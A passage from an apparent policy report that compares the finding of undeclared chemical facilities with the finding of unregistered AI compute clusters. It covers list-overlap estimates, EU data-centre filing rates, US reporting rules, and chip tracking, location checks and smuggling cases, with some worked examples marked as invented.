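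The two lists together contain 140 different firms, because 120 plus 80 counts the 60 shared firms twice. By this estimate, about 20 firms are on neither list.

The calculation assumes that being on one list does not make a firm more likely to be on the other. This is often wrong for chemical companies, because a large manufacturer is more likely than a workshop both to join a trade association and to need an environmental permit. The same large firms then appear on both lists, which makes the overlap too big and the estimate too low.

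The error can be large. In another invented example, 100 large firms and 100 small firms are declarable, and both lists include a much higher share of the large ones.

| | Declarable firms | On list A | On list B | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms | 100 | 90 | 70 | 63 |
| Small firms | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| All firms | 200 | 120 | 80 | 66 |

The formula gives 120 × 80 ÷ 66, or about 145 firms. The lists together contain 134, so the authority would think it was missing about 11 firms when it was really missing 66.

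Estimating large and small firms separately could give a better result. For large firms, 90 × 70 ÷ 63 gives 100, and for small firms, 30 × 10 ÷ 3 also gives 100. Both estimates are correct, but the one for small firms depends on just three firms that appear on both lists. If a clerk found a fourth match, that estimate would fall to 75.

Clerical mistakes can also make the estimate too high. If the authority fails to notice that five firms in the first example appear on both lists under different names, the overlap falls from 60 to 55 and the estimated total rises from 160 to about 175. Using lists that tend to cover different firms, such as one of manufacturers and one of importers, also raises the estimate.

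An authority would get a more useful estimate from lists that include firms for different reasons. Environmental permits and suppliers' customer records are probably a better pair than permits and association membership lists. A third list would help the authority check whether the first two overlap too much. But the method cannot count companies that stay out of all records, because they have no chance of appearing on any list.

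The British annual reports, NACWC's published figures and the OPCW's filing reports do not mention such an estimate. Outsiders cannot calculate one from the published totals, because they would need the names on each list. An AI regulator could try the same calculation with records of chip sales and large grid connections, although the biggest clusters would probably appear in both.

Visiting a random sample of firms would avoid the problem of overlapping lists, but small samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose an authority has cleared 2,000 firms, visits 100 of them at random and finds two that should have declared. Its best estimate is that 40 of the 2,000 should have declared, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about five to 140. The authority would also learn nothing about firms that were never on its candidate list.

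### How much a missed OCPF matters

People who work on chemical weapons verification disagree about how much effort OCPFs deserve. Some see flexible plants as the main gap in the system. Many makers of fine chemicals work in batches, using general-purpose reactors that staff clean and reconnect between orders. Such a plant could switch from making a pesticide ingredient to making a chemical for weapons much more easily than a plant built around a single product. Its staff may also have the right experience, especially if they already work with phosphorus or fluorine compounds, since sarin contains both elements. Routine inspections do not cover plants that nobody has declared.

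Others think the risk is too small to justify the burden. Many OCPFs make bulk products such as methanol or urea in equipment that would be difficult and expensive to convert. Their operators gain nothing from filling in forms, and officials who spend weeks looking for another methanol plant have less time for plants that use scheduled chemicals. A group that wanted to make a weapon could also work in a small workshop that would never have to be declared.

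Both sides have a point, because the category includes very different plants. The Convention's thresholds do not depend on how easily a plant could change products. A dedicated urea plant that produces 100,000 tonnes must file, but the perfume firm, whose reactors were adaptable, did not have to file when it made 150 tonnes. Even if every company complied, some of the most adaptable plants would remain undeclared.

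The value of finding a missed plant also depends on how likely inspectors are to visit it. In 2025 Britain received three inspections at producers of unlisted organic chemicals, and 66 organisations declared such production, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. That is one inspection for every 22 organisations, compared with about one for every 12 in 2024. A newly declared plant could therefore wait many years for a visit, but its operator would not know when inspectors might come. One inspection in each year included sampling and analysis, which can reveal chemicals missing from the paperwork.

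OCPFs have nevertheless become the main target of industrial inspections in Britain. They had no inspections before 2003 but have now had 93, compared with 48 for Schedule 2 sites and eight for Schedule 3 sites. If the OPCW continues to inspect these plants, it makes sense for authorities to look for undeclared ones. It also makes sense to start with batch plants and those that make phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine compounds, because finding two of these probably does more for the Convention than finding 20 methanol plants.

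The published totals would give the opposite impression. NACWC reports a single figure for all Indian OCPFs, and the British series has one column for all unlisted organic chemicals. Twenty methanol plants would therefore raise the Indian count ten times as much as the two batch plants.

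## Which AI clusters would have to register, and what existing data-centre registers show

The Convention measures a chemical plant's activity in kilograms and tonnes, but there is no equally obvious unit for an AI cluster. A regulator could count the chips, add up their computing speed, set a minimum speed for the network between them, or go by the electrical power they need. The best evidence about who would file comes from the EU, which has required larger data centres to report their energy use since 2024. Many have not done so.

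### What a threshold could measure

Chips are the easiest of these measures to check, because an inspector can count them. But a limit set in chips goes out of date as newer chips do more work. Computing speed, in operations per second, is closer to what a regulator probably cares about. A limit on speed has to specify the number format, because many AI chips are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and an operator near the limit would prefer to report the lower figure.

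Network speed separates a cluster from a large room of unconnected machines, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results and need fast links. Servers that host websites mostly don't need them. Electrical power is simple to measure, but a megawatt used by web servers gives the same meter reading as a megawatt used by AI chips.

The table applies three real thresholds to a hypothetical site with 120,000 chips of an older type. Each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, needs 1.2 kW including its share of the server, and exchanges data at 200 gigabits a second (Gbit/s).

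| Threshold | Level | The site's figure | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^20 operations a second, network above 100 Gbit/s | 1.2 × 10^20, at 200 Gbit/s | Yes |
| US proposed rule, 2024 | 10^20 operations a second, network of 300 Gbit/s | 1.2 × 10^20, at 200 Gbit/s | No |
| EU energy reporting | 500 kW of installed IT power | 144,000 kW | Yes |

If the operator upgraded the network to 400 Gbit/s, it would have to report under all three, even though its chips would be the same and its electricity bill about the same.

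The American threshold is also far higher than the European one. A site needs 100,000 of these chips and 120 MW to reach the American threshold of 10^20 operations a second, but only about 420 chips to reach the European threshold of 500 kW. The gap narrows as chips improve. If chips were four times as fast and used twice the power, a site would reach the American threshold with 25,000 chips and 60 MW. A threshold based on speed therefore covers smaller sites over time unless somebody raises it.

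### The American attempt

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the level in the table to report its location and total computing power. The order set the level for a single data centre and let the department change it later.

The department's draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have added the duty to the bureau's existing rules on industrial surveys. The bureau also answers American companies' questions about chemical declarations. The draft kept the order's threshold for computing speed but raised the threshold for network speed to 300 Gbit/s, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing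 Clusters*. Developers would also have had to report any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train.

Every quarter, companies would have reported their plans for the next six months, and the bureau would then have sent them questions. Producers of unlisted organic chemicals declare much later, only after the year has ended. A regulator that knows of a cluster during construction has time to ask about it, although plans change and some reported clusters would never open.

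The duty applied to US persons who developed the models or who acquired or possessed the clusters, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains. It did not depend on who owned the building. According to Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, the bureau expected the duty to affect only a few "well-resourced technology companies", and those that did not comply risked civil and criminal penalties.

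President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security had stopped taking comments on its draft rule in October 2024, and the rule was still only a proposal in February 2026. No company ever had to report under it, so it provides no evidence about how many would have filed.

### Duties in late 2026

The main current duties apply to either data centres or AI model developers. None of the duties in the table requires anyone to register an AI cluster as such.

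| Rule | Who must file | What triggers the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Owner or operator of a data centre | 500 kW of installed IT power |
| German Energy Efficiency Act | Operator of a data centre | Connected power above 300 kW |
| EU AI Act | Developer of a general-purpose model | More than 10^25 operations in training |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer of frontier models | Developing such models; registration from November 2026 |

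EU data centres must file by 15 May each year, usually for the previous calendar year, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). German operators report to BAFA, the federal export-control office, by 31 March, according to a list of members' paperwork from the German chemical industry association, VCI (2025). Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate operators of data centres of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if the centre serves only its owner's business.

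A regulator could not pick out the AI clusters from the European filings. Each filing gives the data centre's name, owner, operator and location, its installed power and energy use, and its server and storage capacity, but not the number or type of chips. A filing for a 20 MW centre could therefore describe a cluster for training AI models or a hall of bank computers.

Germany's government wants at least four times as much computing capacity for AI by 2030, but it too measures capacity by electrical connection. It chose this measure because other countries use it, according to *Monitoring des Ausbaus von Rechenkapazität* (Bundesregierung, 2026), its answer to members of parliament. It has no complete list of data centres that companies are planning or building, partly because the investments are private, though officials have heard about some projects in confidential talks.

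A developer registration such as New York's has the opposite weakness. The state will learn which companies make the largest models, but it could miss a company that owns 100,000 chips and rents them out without developing a model itself.

### How many data centres filed

In the first EU round, which covered 2023, 770 data centres filed. This was 35 per cent of an estimated 2,199, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY prepared with two research institutes. The assessment includes data that arrived as late as June 2025, although the deadline was September 2024.

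| Country | Estimated data centres | Filed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All 27 member states | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

The 65 per cent cannot be taken as the share of operators that broke the rule, because the estimated total of 2,199 centres includes small ones that owed no report. The consultants found no source that separates centres above 500 kW from those below it. Of the 770 centres that filed, 608 were above 500 kW, and the rest were smaller or gave no power figure. If half of the 2,199 were above the threshold, about 55 per cent of the centres that owed a report filed one. If all of them were, the share was 28 per cent.

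The total is uncertain because no member state could say how many data centres it had. The consultants relied mainly on Data Center Map, a commercial directory, and added figures from national associations and the industry. Operators submit most of the directory's entries themselves, and listing is voluntary. The directory also focuses on companies that sell space or computing to others. A bank or carmaker that runs a data centre for its own use has little reason to list it, and the Uptime Institute (2025), which certifies data centres and studies the industry, includes such company-owned centres among those that must report but are unknown to the EU.

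Directories also give different totals. The Commission's assessment uses 456 German centres in its main comparison but 529, from the Cloudscene directory, in an example of its method. Using the higher figure lowers Germany's filing rate from 73 to 63 per cent. By August 2026, Data Center Map listed 562 centres in Germany and almost 2,800 in the EU, according to Eunews (2026). The increase probably reflects both new construction and more complete listings.

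In the Netherlands, the gap narrowed in the second round but remained large. The country published reports from 104 centres in 2025, 24 more than a year earlier, according to the Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025). Estimates of the Dutch total ranged from 184 (the national trade association) to 289 (Cloudscene), so the filing rate was between 36 and 57 per cent.

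The consultants could not match the filings to the directory by name, because the Commission had anonymised them to protect operators' confidentiality and left only the country. They could not tell which of the 456 German centres in the directory were missing from the filings, or whether some of the 335 that filed had never been in the directory. The overlap method also requires names, so they could not use it. The Commission or a national authority could, but the assessment contains no such estimate.

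### Why they did not file, and what the authorities did

At the end of January 2025, operators in three countries could not report to the EU database because those countries had still not named anyone to start the process, according to the Uptime Institute's *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (2025). Another 21 countries had not passed the national rules that reporting required. According to the Commission's assessment, Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect it. Operators also had technical problems, especially when they tried to upload data for many centres at once.

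In November 2025 the Commission opened legal proceedings over the directive against every member state except Czechia, according to *Recherche BigTech Lobbying EnEfG* (2026), a research paper by the German campaign group LobbyControl that cites the newspaper *Tagesspiegel*. Czechia had supplied no filings in the first round, which suggests that putting a directive into national law does not ensure that companies obey it.

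The consultants also invited authorities and industry associations in countries with few or no filings to take part in surveys and interviews. They received one reply, which contained only ranges of numbers, and they could not use it.

Germany had the highest filing rate of the large countries, but its government does not know whether every operator that owed a report filed one. The government (Bundesregierung) said so in *Klimawirkung und Monitoring der Nachhaltigkeit der IT des Bundes bei Rechenzentren* (2026), when members of parliament asked about the 2025 deadlines. Officials compare the filings with public information and the previous year's register. If something doesn't match, they ask the operator in writing for an explanation. By May 2026 they had done this in six cases and had closed or dropped five.

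Six letters is very few compared with the first-round gap of 121 German centres, even if many of those were too small to have to file. Comparing filings with last year's register can reveal an operator that has stopped filing or whose figures have changed a lot, but officials will notice one that has never filed only if they search the public information for names missing from the register. The law allows fines, but when asked how many fine proceedings it had opened, the government referred back to the six letters.

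The federal government uses 157 or 167 data centres of at least 100 kW (the answer gives both figures), but only seven of them were in the register in December 2025. Many of the others may fall below 300 kW or be exempt, but outsiders cannot check this because the government withheld the centres' energy use for security reasons.

Some operators may also have withheld data because they worried about confidentiality. The Netherlands released figures for individual data centres, which the Uptime Institute says damaged trust. In 2025, 27 per cent of the Dutch centres that filed left out both their total energy use and the share used by IT equipment. These centres had 48 per cent of the reported floor space. The Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that concerns about coverage and quality continued after the second round.

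A new EU rating scheme could make non-filers easier to notice. Under rules that the Commission announced in September 2026, its database would generate an electronic label from each filing, with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. Parliament and the member states have two months to object. If customers start asking for the label, a large centre without one will have to explain why, though a centre that would get poor grades might still prefer not to file.

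### Owners and tenants

Colocation centres made up 54 per cent of the EU filers. In these centres, the owner provides space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own servers. The European Commission assessment gives this arrangement as one reason for missing reports, because the owner may not have its tenants' data and its contracts may forbid it to share the data it has.

This explains incomplete filings better than missing ones, because a landlord with uncooperative tenants could still have sent in a partial form. It knows its own name, its address and how much power it has installed. The EU rules also let colocation centres estimate their server capacity in the first two rounds, and let any operator leave out most of its energy figures in the first round if it gave reasons.

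For an AI register, the tenant's information would matter much more. Suppose a property company owns a 40 MW building, and a cloud company leases it, installs 30,000 chips and rents them to an AI developer. The property company knows how much power the building can draw, but perhaps not which chips are inside. The cloud company knows that, but may not know what the developer is training on them. The developer does know, but may never have visited the building. If the law says only that "the operator" must register, each company could honestly believe that one of the others has done it.

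The chemical rule mostly avoids this by tying the duty to a plant site under a single operational control. The company that runs the reactors normally also knows what they produce. When several firms share a chemical park, each has a separate site and its own declaration. The closest equivalent for AI would be to put the duty on the company that controls the chips, which in the example is the cloud company. The American proposal did this by naming those who acquire or possess a cluster.

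Even then, the regulator would have to decide what counts as one cluster. Three tenants with 40,000 chips each could share a building and each stay below a threshold of 100,000. One tenant could split 120,000 chips between two buildings on opposite sides of a street and claim to have two clusters. The Convention counts separate plants on the same site towards a single total for unlisted organic chemicals, and an AI rule could similarly add up all the chips that one company controls within a certain distance.

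A German bill before parliament in July 2026 would keep the reporting duty on data-centre operators but require the companies that run IT equipment in their buildings to help them meet it, according to the Bundesregierung. Operators could no longer say that their tenants have no duty to help, though they would still have to chase them for figures.

An AI regulator could go further by requiring tenants to register their clusters and landlords to list every tenant that uses more than a certain amount of power. The regulator could then compare the two, as the OPCW compares exporters' and importers' figures. If a landlord reported a 36 MW tenant that had not registered, the regulator would have the tenant's name and address. The comparison would not work if landlord and tenant were the same company, which is common for the largest clusters.

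### Others who might not register

The number of operators that would fail to register out of ignorance, as some chemical firms do, depends on the threshold. A company that can spend billions of dollars on a cluster of 100,000 chips can also pay lawyers to read the rules. A 500 kW threshold could cover a university or an investment firm with a few hundred chips and nobody who follows AI law. The EU figures are probably a better guide to these smaller operators. Only 55 of the filers reported more than 10 MW, and the assessment does not estimate how many centres of that size exist, so it is unclear whether large operators file more reliably than small ones.

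The perfume firm could stay under its threshold only by making less, but an operator just under a computing threshold could also keep a slower network, put the next batch of chips in another building, or report the cluster's speed in a number format that gives a lower figure. Other operators would cross the threshold by accident, because companies often add chips in stages. A duty to report planned expansions, like the one in the American proposal, would give the regulator warning of both.

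The European registers provide almost no evidence about deliberate hiding. The Commission's assessment attributes the problems to government delays, missing data and technical trouble, and does not mention operators concealing sites. Operators had little to gain from hiding, since the reports concern energy and water. A company that had trained a model in breach of a ban or a licence would have a much stronger motive, and would be very unlikely to submit its address to a voluntary directory. A regulator would need records from the company's chip or electricity suppliers to find it.

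## Tracing AI chips from sale to site

A company that keeps its cluster off the register still has to get its chips from a supplier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that a handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips and fewer than 20 factories make them. By comparison, the US chemical industry had over 12,000 plants in 2006. A regulator could quickly list every maker of AI chips, and each maker would know its own customers.

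Chips get harder to trace further along the supply chain. A chip usually passes through a server maker, and often a distributor, before a cloud company or other buyer switches it on. Any of them may sell it to someone the chip maker has never dealt with.

### Who knows where the chips went

The table shows what each company would probably know from its ordinary business records. It does not describe legal duties to keep them.

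| Company | What its records would probably show | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Number of chips made for each designer | Who bought them |
| Chip designer, such as Nvidia | Sales to server makers and large customers | Later sales by those companies |
| Server maker, such as Gigabyte | Chips in each server, buyer, delivery address | Where the buyer moved the server |
| Distributor or reseller | Customer, price, delivery address | Whether the customer kept the server |
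| Cloud company | Location of its servers, names of its customers | Whether a customer rents the computing on to others |
| Owner of the building | Tenant, power supplied | Number and type of chips |

Some chips are never sold. Google designs AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them in its own data centres. A regulator looking for those chips would need Google's internal records or the factory's count of how many it made.

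The trail for other chips usually ends when they are resold. In 2026 Bloomberg found servers in a Shanghai data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are too advanced to be sold legally to China. Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to an unnamed customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the technology site Lowyat.NET. Gigabyte's delivery record may have been accurate when the servers left, but it didn't show where they went after Malaysia.

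The same article reports that Malaysia's trade minister had urged Nvidia, a foreign company, to disclose which companies in Malaysia were buying its chips. A regulator with a power like New Zealand's, which lets officials demand information from any person, could ask local importers and distributors instead. It would have more trouble getting answers from a seller abroad. Resellers also work across borders, so a server and its invoice could easily be in different countries. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that one American reseller, International Computer Concepts, has its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia.

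### Counting the chips

With delivery records, a regulator can estimate how many chips are missing from its register before it knows who has them:

chips to explain = chips delivered − chips exported − chips retired − chips at registered sites

Suppose, with invented figures, that suppliers have delivered 60,000 AI chips to a country and the regulator has no record of any leaving the country or going out of use. Registered sites hold 48,000, so 12,000 are unaccounted for. At an assumed 1.4 kW each, including the server and cooling, those chips would draw about 17 MW if they all ran at once. The assumed figure is slightly higher than Scher and Thiergart's estimate for Nvidia's older H100 chip, which is about 6 MW for 5,000 chips, or 1.2 kW each.

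The result depends heavily on the delivery figure. Suppose that it could be wrong by 5 per cent, or 3,000 chips, in either direction.

| Recorded deliveries of 60,000 are | True deliveries | Chips to explain | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 too high | 57,000 | 9,000 | 12.6 MW |
| Correct | 60,000 | 12,000 | 16.8 MW |
| 3,000 too low | 63,000 | 15,000 | 21 MW |

Because the regulator is subtracting one large number from another, a 5 per cent error in deliveries becomes a 25 per cent error in the number of chips unaccounted for. This percentage grows as more chips are registered. If registered sites held 57,000 chips, only 3,000 would be left to explain, and the error could account for all of them. The method is therefore better at showing that a register is badly incomplete than at finding the last unregistered cluster.

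Most of the 12,000 chips could also be in places that don't need to register. If the register covered clusters of at least 5,000 chips, the 12,000 might be in two large clusters that should have registered, or in 300 laboratories with 40 chips each. Some might be spares in a warehouse.

AI chips are harder to total than chemicals in one respect, because they last for years. A textile mill uses up its flame retardant, and the chemical authority starts a new count each January. The chip regulator has to add up several years of deliveries, so old mistakes stay in the total. If it missed 3,000 chips a year for five years, its total would be 15,000 short.

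It would also have to begin with the chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart write that there are millions of these worldwide and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. They think governments could locate a significant fraction of them with enough political will and new laws, and that the small number of chip makers would help.

Retirements are another weak point, because an operator could report that it had scrapped 2,000 old chips and then sell them. The regulator could ask for the recycling company's receipt, but having an inspector watch the chips being shredded would be stronger evidence.

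### Following chips through their working lives

Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which data-centre operators list their chips and their locations, and entries are updated when chips change owners. They rate its feasibility as high and think it would take less than a year to develop. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers may be able to train one model across many small sites. A government could probably hide 5,000 chips at each site.

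Random checks could make such a registry more reliable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking the location and owner of a random sample of chips, from the factory until their destruction, and possibly exempting people with only a few chips. Inspectors could use cameras and hard-to-fake identification numbers.

Checking a small random sample can reveal that chips are missing. Suppose a company has registered 10,000 chips at one site but secretly moved 500 of them. An inspector picks 60 serial numbers at random from the company's list and asks to see those chips. The chance that all 60 are there is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

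An unregistered company gives the regulator no list to sample from, so the regulator could instead pick 60 serial numbers from the chip makers' sales records and trace each one. In the invented country, a fifth of the chips are outside the register, so about 12 of the 60 traces should lead to an unregistered owner. Most of these owners would probably be small users, but a large cluster would have a good chance of appearing in the sample because it has so many chips.

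Baker and colleagues have less confidence in records from the companies that supply data centres with other equipment. They list these records, along with financial audits, among 15 methods they consider useful only as supplements, because each is either too limited in scope or clearly possible to evade. But they point out that a company trying to evade a weak check may expose itself to a stronger one. For example, a company that hides a data centre in an unusual place may need specialist contractors, whose staff could report it.

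Supplier records may be more useful to a domestic regulator than to governments checking one another, which is the main subject of both papers. Scher and Thiergart assume a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating, and such a state could order its suppliers to lie. A company usually can't, and its regulator can demand records of the same sale from both the buyer and the seller. The regulator could sensibly start with network equipment, because a cluster needs fast links. A firm that has bought high-speed switches for 8,000 chips but registered nothing should be able to explain what they are for.

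Scher and Thiergart write that focusing on data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where those being regulated are less determined to cheat. Neither paper reports a trial of a chip registry, and Scher and Thiergart's feasibility rating for one is their own estimate. Baker and colleagues based their analysis on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and their paper had not been through formal peer review. They conclude that states could eventually become confident in checks on large-scale AI, but that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested.

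### Checking a chip's location remotely

A regulator could avoid some visits if it could locate chips remotely. In one method, a server at a known location sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the response takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If the response arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow down the chip's location.

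The chip signs its answer with a secret digital key, so another device cannot answer in its place. According to Scher and Thiergart, protecting this key is the main security problem. Somebody who extracted the key could put it in a cheap computer near the declared site and move the real chip abroad. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough against the most capable governments, and they expect more secure chips to take at least two years. Adding a separate secure processor to existing chips might be faster, but somebody would have to find the chips first.

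Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners could route location signals through other networks or disable them fairly easily. Measuring how long the signals take to travel answers part of this objection, because rerouting adds delay, which can make a chip seem farther away but not closer. It doesn't help if the owner unplugs the connection. Hoefer also argues that a chip's location means little by itself, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This matters more for export controls than for a cluster register, because the regulator would ask owners to name the chips' users anyway.

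The larger difficulty for a register is the precision of location checks. An export-control officer may only need to know which country a chip is in, but a regulator looking for a cluster needs to know which building. In accounting for chips, location checks would mainly help by showing how many of the missing ones had left the country.

### Location rules in late 2026

The most widely publicised tool is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence. A read-only program on the customer's servers collects data about the chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On newer chips, the tool can also verify cryptographically that the hardware is genuine.

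On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The US Bureau of Industry and Security could then use information from the tool in its audits. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. It has not said when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that it has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse.

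The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024, so 100,000 chips is at most 7 per cent of one year's shipments of one model. The new requirement will raise the number of chips covered, but it doesn't apply to American cloud companies or to foreign buyers that aren't neoclouds.

The Chip Security Act would have the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the act in the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

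Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the bill would allow site inspections, sworn statements from companies, or location signals. A sworn statement is another declaration by the company, with the same weakness as a chemical firm's letter saying it has nothing to declare. Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*, describes location signals as the hardest to evade, and reports that a Washington research centre found them the cheapest.

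Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). A few weeks later, Nvidia decided to require its own tool, which makes Foster's account more plausible, at least for a tool that identifies the country a chip is in.

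The bill would not help an American regulator find a cluster in Ohio, because it applies only to chips that leave the United States. A regulator elsewhere might benefit, but only if the Commerce Department shared what it learned. Foster has said he will propose a stricter law in 2027, under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before it connected. If that worked, an operator without a licence would have great trouble running a cluster, even if nobody had found it.

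### How reliable end-user records are

An end-user record names the company that is supposed to keep and use the chips. Most of the public evidence about how reliable these records are comes from smuggling cases.

In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. In November 2025 it had charged three others over shipments through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes both cases. American prosecutors are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, over alleged smuggling, according to Infobae. Megaspeed says it obeys export-control law and will cooperate.

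The office of US senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with deals of more than $100 million (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024. That would equal 7 to 9 per cent of the H100s that Nvidia was expected to ship that year, although the estimate may include other models. Nvidia has said that the diversion authorities and journalists have found is insignificant, but it has a commercial reason to play the problem down. Sponsors of new laws have a reason to exaggerate it.

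Charges don't prove guilt, and these cases came to light because somebody was already suspicious. They show that chips sold to a real company in a permitted country can end up somewhere else, but not how often this happens in ordinary sales. A random check of end-user records would give a much better estimate of that. Smugglers to China also have an unusually strong motive to falsify records. A company that forgot to register a cluster has no reason to falsify its invoices, so a domestic regulator may find that most sales records are accurate.

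Employees may know when the records are wrong. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, a bill that would pay people who report illegal chip exports 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days. A similar reward for reporting unregistered clusters could prompt reports from the warehouse staff and technicians who handle the servers. Baker and colleagues give whistleblower programmes a more central role than supplier records, but consider the programmes' effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

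### What cloud customers can reveal

Sales records won't show which companies rent a cluster instead of buying chips. Some Chinese AI companies have rented computing from data centres abroad because they could not buy the chips themselves, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The Commerce Department responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that serves customers from countries that are not allowed to buy them, as eTeknix's *NVIDIA Requires Cloud AI Providers to Reveal GPU Locations* explains. Sellers have to ask the data centre about its customers to know whether they need a licence. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give the department explicit authority over this kind of renting.

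These checks are meant to find forbidden customers, so a cloud company with an unregistered cluster could easily pass them if all its customers were allowed. Asking customers about their suppliers would be more useful for a register. New York will soon have a list of companies that develop the largest models. A regulator with such a list could require each developer to name every company from which it rents AI chips, then compare the answers with the register. This is the same method as asking the soap factory who sells it esters. A cloud company that rents 10,000 chips to a known developer would be hard to miss, unless it did so through an intermediary, which the regulator would also have to question.

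A cloud company's records can also show when a large customer leaves. If a developer that rented 20,000 chips stops renting but keeps releasing models, it has probably found another supplier or built its own cluster, and the regulator can ask which.

### Customs entries and prices

For chips made abroad, the regulator can use customs entries to count deliveries without relying on the chip maker. But the international customs codes are too broad to identify AI hardware. AI processors share a code with those in cars and washing machines, and an AI server can have the same code as one that handles a company's email. The regulator would also need to know how many chips each server contains, which the importer may not have written on the form.

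Price could help separate AI servers from ordinary ones. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so the chips in a server with eight of them are worth $240,000, far more than an ordinary office server. The regulator could ask customs for records of all servers with a declared value above, say, $100,000, and write to the importers. A dishonest importer could declare a lower value, but would then risk trouble with the tax authorities as well.

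Once servers are in the country, they are much easier to move than a chemical plant. A perfume firm that sold its reactors would have to stop production for months, but a hundred servers sold by a cloud company could be running in another building within days if it had power and cooling ready. A regulator that updated its register once a year could have the wrong address for months, so it would make sense to require both buyer and seller to report large transfers within a few weeks.

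### Tracing the 12,000

In the invented country, the regulator demands sales lists from the local offices of chip designers, server makers and distributors. It checks the serial numbers against the register and looks up the last known owner of each chip missing from it.

| Last known owner | Chips | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 90 universities and companies | 4,000 | All below the 5,000-chip threshold |
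| Registered operators | 1,500 | Spares that they had left off their forms |
| A second-hand dealer | 1,000 | Unsold stock, which an inspector has counted |
| A leasing company | 5,500 | None given |

The leasing company has never registered a cluster. When the regulator sends it a written demand, it replies that it sold all 5,500 chips eight months ago to a firm that has since closed. The delivery address on the leasing company's invoices is an empty warehouse near a port.

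At $30,000 each, these chips cost about $165 million. The regulator can ask the leasing company's bank where the money came from, and the haulage company where its lorries went after the warehouse. Customs has no record of an export, but the chips could have left the country under the wrong customs code. If they are still in the country and running, they are drawing about 7.7 MW of power.

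## Finding a cluster from electricity, permits and imagery

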